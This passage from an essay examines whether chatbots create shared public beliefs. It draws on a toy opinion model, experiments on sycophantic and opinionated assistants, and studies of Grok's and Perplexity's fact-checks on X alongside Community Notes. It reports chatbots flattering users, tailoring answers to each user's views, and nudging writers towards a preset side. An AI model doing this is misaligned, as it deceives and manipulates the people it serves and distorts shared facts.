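A simple model shows how these things interact. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose opinions on some question run from 0 to 100 and a chatbot's untailored answer sits at a point c. A user at x hears an answer at c + t(x − c), where t is the amount of tailoring. If t is 0, everybody hears the same answer. If t is 1, each user hears his own opinion back, and if t is more than 1, he hears an exaggerated version of it. After each talk the user moves a fraction w of the way from his own opinion to what he heard:

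new x = x + w[c + t(x − c) − x] = x − w(1 − t)(x − c)

Each talk therefore multiplies the user's distance from c by 1 − w(1 − t). The gap between two users of the same chatbot changes by the same factor. Burn-Murdoch's simulation formula is the special case in which w is 0.2 and t is 0.

Let two users start at 20 and 80, a gap of 60, and let w be 0.1. After ten talks, the gap is:

| Tailoring (t) | Factor per talk | Gap after ten talks |
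|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 36 |
| 1.2 | 1.02 | 73 |

Bisbee and colleagues found in their audit that chatbots can lean towards each user. If this tailoring is only partial, users' beliefs still converge, but more slowly. Chatbots drive users apart only if t exceeds 1, meaning that users hear something more extreme than they already believe.

Some forms of sycophancy might push users' beliefs apart. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, say that a chatbot will probably encourage both a user who suspects that films are getting longer and one who suspects that they are getting shorter. If each user then returns with a bolder claim, the two move apart. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model in which this loop traps even a perfectly rational user. Allan Brooks's three weeks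 with ChatGPT looked much the same. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, however, one talk with an ordinary chatbot closed about 21 percent of the gap, compared with about 3 percent for a more sycophantic version. In terms of the model, t stayed below 1 for the ordinary chatbot and was close to 1 for the more sycophantic one.

In Burn-Murdoch's formula, using different chatbots also slows convergence and limits how far it can go. Suppose the user at 20 consults a chatbot centred on 40, the user at 80 consults one centred on 60, and t is 0.5. After ten talks the users are at 28 and 72, so the gap is 44, compared with 36 if they had shared a chatbot. However long they continue, the gap will never fall below 20, the distance between the two centres, because each user drifts towards his own chatbot's centre.

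The model leaves out forgetting, which may matter as much as tailoring. If t is 0 but each user slips halfway back to his original opinion between talks, the gap after each talk settles at about 49. Ten talks then achieve little more than two, because users lose most of what they gain. More frequent talks would help by leaving less time to slip back.

It also treats w as the same for everyone. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which had 336 participants, people with moderate views seemed easier to convince, while some with more extreme views dug in when the chatbot disagreed with them. For those who dug in, w would be zero or negative, and a chatbot that gave everyone the same answer could bring moderates closer together while leaving people with extreme views where they were or further out. The model also leaves out friends,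 family and newspapers, which keep influencing people between conversations, and companies, which move c whenever they release a new version.

### What people say without arguing

In nearly all these experiments, people discussed a disputed question and then rated their opinion on it. Berger and Luckmann thought that people maintain their shared reality mostly through casual remarks about other things, like the couple's goodbye at the door.

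Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, came closer to this. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with the help of an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant changed the opinions that independent judges found in the posts, and it shifted the writers' own attitudes in a survey afterwards. Because the post and the survey concerned the same question, the study did not test the effect of a casual remark made while discussing something else. But it shows that an assistant can shift people's views by helping them with a task, without debating them or giving them an argument to resist.

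Song and colleagues found that after practising with a chatbot that agreed with everything they said, people used more agreeable language in an online discussion with another person. The study had 83 participants. If the result holds more widely, chatbots could change how people confirm one another's reality without changing what anyone believes about the topic.

Another mismatch with the theory is that the experiments measure changes in opinion, while a plausibility structure mostly keeps beliefs as they are. A conversation that fully maintained someone's sense of reality would register as no change. To detect this effect, researchers would have to remove a source of support, for example by asking regular users to give up their chatbots for several months and checking whether they became less sure of things they used to take for granted.

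Measures of certainty are the closest substitute so far. After talking with an ordinary chatbot, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were more certain that they had made the right decision, by 0.14 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer and 0.12 on the others. At the same time, their choices became more alike, as did their guesses about what other participants had chosen.

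## Whether the same private answers make a shared public reality

People can agree without knowing it. If ten neighbours each ask a chatbot the same question, all ten may believe the answer while each assumes the other nine disagree. None of them can take the answer for granted in conversation until they believe that the others accept it too. A belief about what other people believe is called a second-order belief.

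### What an announcement adds to a private answer

Suppose a city of a million people has had a scare about its tap water, and the water is now safe. Every resident learns this from a chatbot at home and believes it, but doesn't know what the others believe, so they all keep acting as though some people still feared the water. A café owner keeps selling bottled water because he doesn't know what his customers have heard. His customers keep ordering it to avoid a fuss, because they don't know what he thinks.

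Now suppose the mayor announces the news in front of all million residents and drinks a glass from the tap. They learn the same fact as before, but this time the café owner and his customers have seen each other hear it, and each side knows that the other noticed. The fact is now common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. The next morning the café owner can put a jug of tap water on every table without explaining himself.

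The casual remarks that Berger and Luckmann thought important depend on this kind of knowledge. A husband can mention the office without explanation because he knows his wife knows about it, and she knows that he knows.

People who agree can remain unaware of it indefinitely if nobody speaks up. Suppose nine of the ten people at a dinner accept some fact, but each guesses that only four of the ten do, and each will mention it only if he expects at least half the table to agree. Nobody mentions it, and everyone takes the silence as a sign that his guess was right. A chatbot that privately persuades the tenth guest doesn't change what the guests expect of each other, but a guest who states the fact aloud and gets some nods could change the whole table's expectations within a minute.

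A chatbot user could in principle work out what his neighbours believe, but only by assuming that they had asked the same question, received the same answer and believed it. Americans who watched the network news could safely assume most of this about each other, but chatbot users have less reason to, because several companies supply the answers and chatbots are known to flatter their users. In the audit by Bisbee and colleagues, ChatGPT answered some users more bluntly than others about illegal voting in 2020, so a user who assumed that his neighbour had received exactly the same answer would have been partly wrong.

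### Guesses about other people's choices

Little direct evidence exists on how chatbots affect second-order beliefs. Conlon and Schwardmann collected some in their experiment on thirty decisions. After each decision, participants guessed what share of the others had chosen more than a set amount, such as sending a stranger more than $1.50. A guess within five percentage points of the truth could earn them 25 cents.

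Participants expected other people to be like themselves. Without a chatbot, those who leaned towards a high answer guessed that more people had chosen a high answer than those who leaned towards a low one did, a gap of 0.57 standard deviations. A conversation with an ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.11 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The more sycophantic chatbot had no detectable effect. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people treated the ordinary chatbot as a source of information about what others would choose.

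The chatbot also narrowed the gap between people's own choices by about a fifth, so a simpler explanation is possible. If people guess at others' choices partly by looking at their own, their guesses would move closer together even if they learned nothing about each other. The estimate also falls to 0.07 without adjustments for differences between people and between tasks, and an effect that small could be due to chance.

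Even if we accept the result, it is weak evidence about a society. Minutes after a short chat, participants guessed what strangers in the same study had done with small sums and unfamiliar puzzles. Conlon and Schwardmann did not ask them what their neighbours believed about vaccines or an election, or what their neighbours expected them to believe.

### A referee on X

Most chatbot conversations are private, but Grok answers publicly when users of X tag it in a reply. Perplexity, an AI search company, has offered a similar bot there. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected all the English-language fact-checking requests they could identify that users sent to either bot between February and September 2025. They counted 1,671,841, or 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots. A later version of the study reports 1,555,275. Most requests concerned politics,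 economics and current events. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* reports that the question in its title was the most common message Grok received in its first six months on X.

Rand wrote on Bluesky that Republicans were 59 percent more likely than Democrats to use Grok, and Democrats were 16 percent more likely to use Perplexity. Both groups asked more often about Republicans' posts, and Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to be the target of a request. Both bots also rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often, so Grok often corrected the party that used it more.

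Renault and colleagues then compared the verdicts with each other and, on a sample of 100 posts, with those of human fact-checkers.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Grok and Perplexity, on posts both rated | 52.6% |
| Grok's bot and human fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity's bot and human fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Grok 4 through its developer interface and human fact-checkers | 64% |
| Human fact-checkers with each other | 64.0% |

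In 13.6 percent of cases, one bot called a post true and the other called it false. In about another third, they disagreed more mildly. Chatbots agreed far more often on multiple-choice questions about BBC reports, where Gemini and Grok gave the same correct answer at least nine times in ten. Posts that people argue about are often vague or half true, and professional fact-checkers also disagreed about more than a third of them. In the later version of the study, with 188 posts, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3 percent of the time.

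Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, had a Perplexity model judge a sample of the claims that Grok had judged in January and February 2026. When the Perplexity model could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 percent of its "false" ones, and contradicted the rest. Two people who ask different bots about a disputed post may therefore fairly often get answers that differ in how definite they are, but usually not opposite answers.

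In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that the bots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But when participants knew that a verdict came from Grok, their response depended on their party, which did not happen when they knew it came from Perplexity.

### How many people see the answer

Anyone can read Grok's replies on X, but most reach few people. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 exchanges from the first three months after X integrated Grok in March 2025. The median reply from Grok was displayed 44 times and received no likes, reposts or replies. About 77 percent of users called on Grok only once. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026), which sampled a later period from August to November, found that half of Grok's replies had 20 or fewer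 views after 48 hours.

In *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million posts from conversations involving Grok. Grok's replies averaged about 39 likes, while human replies averaged about 55. Within the same conversation, Grok's posts drew 8 percent fewer likes and 37 percent fewer replies than people's. Migliarini and colleagues conclude that users will question Grok and argue with it but seldom give it the approval they give each other.

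Grok's usual answer is thus more like a remark overheard at the next table than the mayor's announcement. It can still create common knowledge on a small scale, because everyone in a thread can see the answer and knows the others can see it too. Mei and colleagues found that people ask for fact-checks more often deep in a thread, where an argument is already under way, and that Grok sometimes serves as a "truth arbiter" between users who disagree. This might settle a dispute among five people, but millions of such disputes would produce a consensus only if the participants carried the same answers into other conversations, which none of these studies tracked.

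People outside those threads may still have some idea of what Grok tells others. In September 2026, Wack and Warren asked 1,000 American adults how often Grok answers "true" when someone asks it to check a claim. The median guess was between 45 and 54 percent, and the actual figure was 51.4 percent among posts that received a definite verdict. The match may not reflect knowledge, because someone with no idea would also be likely to pick the middle of the scale.

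### Ridicule, or the other side's machine

In Berger and Luckmann's account, a man suppresses a doubt because he can picture his friends smiling at it. Grok's public verdicts might work the same way if people held back claims for fear that somebody would tag Grok to contradict them. Some users do tag Grok to mock a poster, and its reply gives them a reason for the ridicule. Wack and Warren had a language model sort the requests in their sample, and it classed 24 percent as rhetorical or as containing no question. Only some of these were mockery, and other researchers using different definitions found much smaller shares of joking requests.

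It is harder to tell whether this makes anyone hold back, because posts people decide not to write leave no trace. The nearest evidence comes from Isolde Hegemann, who showed Republican participants fictional posts, attributed to other Republicans, that contained real statements by Donald Trump. Fact-checks attributed to AI reduced engagement with the misleading posts more than fact-checks by independent organisations did. Engagement is usually public, so some participants may have wanted to avoid looking foolish, or they may have believed the correction.

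Ridicule also works only when it comes from people whose opinion the target values, so someone who thinks a chatbot belongs to his opponents can dismiss its answers. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this with 2,144 Americans, who each discussed with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT persuaded people less when they had been led to see it as politically biased. This suggests that a politician who cannot change a chatbot's answers can still reduce their influence by calling the chatbot partisan.

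In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), Benjamin Horne and colleagues found instead that chatbots reduced trust in false headlines equally well whether or not readers thought the chatbot shared their politics. The results may differ because people have less at stake in a headline than in a misconception they already hold. A chatbot with an unfamiliar political leaning may also provoke less feeling than Grok, which most users of X associate with Elon Musk. Horne and colleagues also found that chatbots changed readers' trust in the news even when the verdict was wrong or inconclusive, so a chatbot that both sides accept can mislead both.

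### Trust and the choice of chatbot

Suspicion of political bias in chatbots is common in the United States but far from universal. *Voters are using AI to fact check* reports a Rainey Center poll in which about half of voters thought AI tools were biased. Forty percent of that half, or about a fifth of all voters, thought the bias was liberal. According to Stanford GSB, a study of political answers by Andrew Hall and his colleagues found that Republicans and Democrats both perceived a lean to the left, and that more users trusted the answers when the researchers prompted the models to be neutral. Republicans and Democrats therefore agree to some extent about which way chatbots lean, and a company could gain trust by correcting for it.

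Trust in a particular product can be much more partisan. Rand reports that trust in Grok is highly polarized and describes the pattern on X as "different political tribes, different AI referees". These figures are all American, so they don't measure how far people elsewhere trust chatbots. They also can't be used to tell whether young people trust chatbots more than older people do.

The split between Grok and Perplexity is the best evidence so far that people choose chatbots by politics, because X users could tag either one just as easily. But it covers only two bots, on a single platform whose owner is a political figure. Republicans may also have used Grok more because it was X's own product and they felt more at home on X by then. Most people who consult a chatbot use ChatGPT or Gemini, which have no such obvious political allegiance. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI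 inevitable?*, which tested five mainstream chatbots and two openly political ones, describes a market divided along ideological lines as a future risk.

Chatbots with different brands can give the same account of the facts. Truth Social's question-answering tool runs on Perplexity's technology, as DiResta notes, so Trump's supporters there get answers from the same company whose bot Democrats favour on X. They can also check a claim without leaving the platform. But if each side thinks its own chatbot is honest and the other's is propaganda, even identical answers will not lead either side to expect the other to agree.

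American newspapers were once divided in a similar way. In 1870 nearly 90 percent of the urban dailies that covered politics advertised a link to a party, according to research by Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin that Free Systems cites. In the twentieth century, as printing became cheaper and journalism became a profession, papers began to compete on neutral facts as well. A market that sorts people by party can evidently change, though the change in newspapers took decades.

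### Notes that opponents have to approve

X also has a fact-checking system, Community Notes, that gives readers some evidence of agreement. Volunteers write short notes on posts and other volunteers rate them. X displays a note only if contributors who usually rate notes differently agree that it is helpful. A reader who sees one therefore learns that a post is misleading and that people who often disagree have accepted this. Someone who reads Grok's reply learns only what Grok concluded, and in Wack and Warren's sample only 30 percent of its answers named a source or gave a link.

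Requiring agreement makes Community Notes slow and displayed notes rare. Bobek and colleagues found that Grok typically answered within three minutes, while the first note to be rated helpful typically appeared 21 hours after the post. Only 3.3 percent of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's main sample carried a displayed note. The rules also prevent X from displaying notes that confirm a post, so none of the 2,981 confirming notes that contributors had written on questioned posts appeared beneath them. Grok can confirm posts, and its verdict was "true" for 40 percent of those on which it gave an answer.

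Grok may be drawing people away from Community Notes, the slower system. Indicator describes a study in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected the trend in Community Notes activity from the three months before Grok's arrival. Over the next three months, requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Three months is a short baseline, and something else may have changed at the same time. Bobek and colleagues found no significant link between how often users asked Grok about a post and whether that post received a helpful note, so any effect probably comes from people becoming less willing to take part in general.

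A chatbot can also write a fact-checking note and leave people to judge it. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) found that raters with different political views rated AI-written notes on X more favourably than human-written ones. By January 2026, AI contributors were writing about 18 percent of the notes rated helpful, according to Indicator. This arrangement would stop working if the volunteers who rate the notes left, but it avoids the objection that chatbot users are not a group, because the volunteers are a group and can see that their opponents have agreed.

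### What a public needs besides agreement

*AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives a more general reason why matching beliefs may not be enough. Following the philosopher John Dewey, it argues that a public forms when people affected by a common problem recognise it and act on it together. They come to see themselves as a group through feedback loops, in which their beliefs shape what the group stands for and the group shapes them in turn. The essay criticises the idea that democracy consists of collecting individuals' opinions and finding the best point of agreement, which AI looks well suited to do.

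Its main example is ISAIAH, a multi-faith organisation in Minnesota whose members include churches, 46 Islamic centres and community groups, and about 500 child-care centres. In 2022 the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected the right to abortion. ISAIAH's progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim coalition and some rural members supported the decision. The organisation had spent years negotiating what its members wanted from each other in regular meetings, including four hours every other Monday for its organisers. It stayed together, and in 2023 it helped pass a large package of social legislation with a majority of one in the state senate.

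ISAIAH's members acted together as a public while disagreeing about one of the most divisive questions in American life. A million chatbot users might be unable to act together even if they agreed about that question. The essay describes a similar weakness in campaigns that use AI to send each type of voter a different message. These campaigns may win an election, but their supporters have no ties to one another and no practice in settling their differences.

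One success chosen by sympathetic writers cannot show how often organising works. The essay concedes that organised groups can be destructive; civic associations in Weimar Germany, for example, helped the Nazis rise. Agreeing on facts also requires less than forming a political coalition, as people came to agree that the earth goes round the sun without attending regular meetings.

The argument is stronger for facts that determine who holds power. A party leader who doubts that the other side would leave office after losing may refuse to leave office himself, so each side's conduct depends on what it expects of the other. If a chatbot privately convinces both parties' voters that an election was honest, each side may still expect the other to reject the result. They would find out otherwise only by hearing each other accept it.
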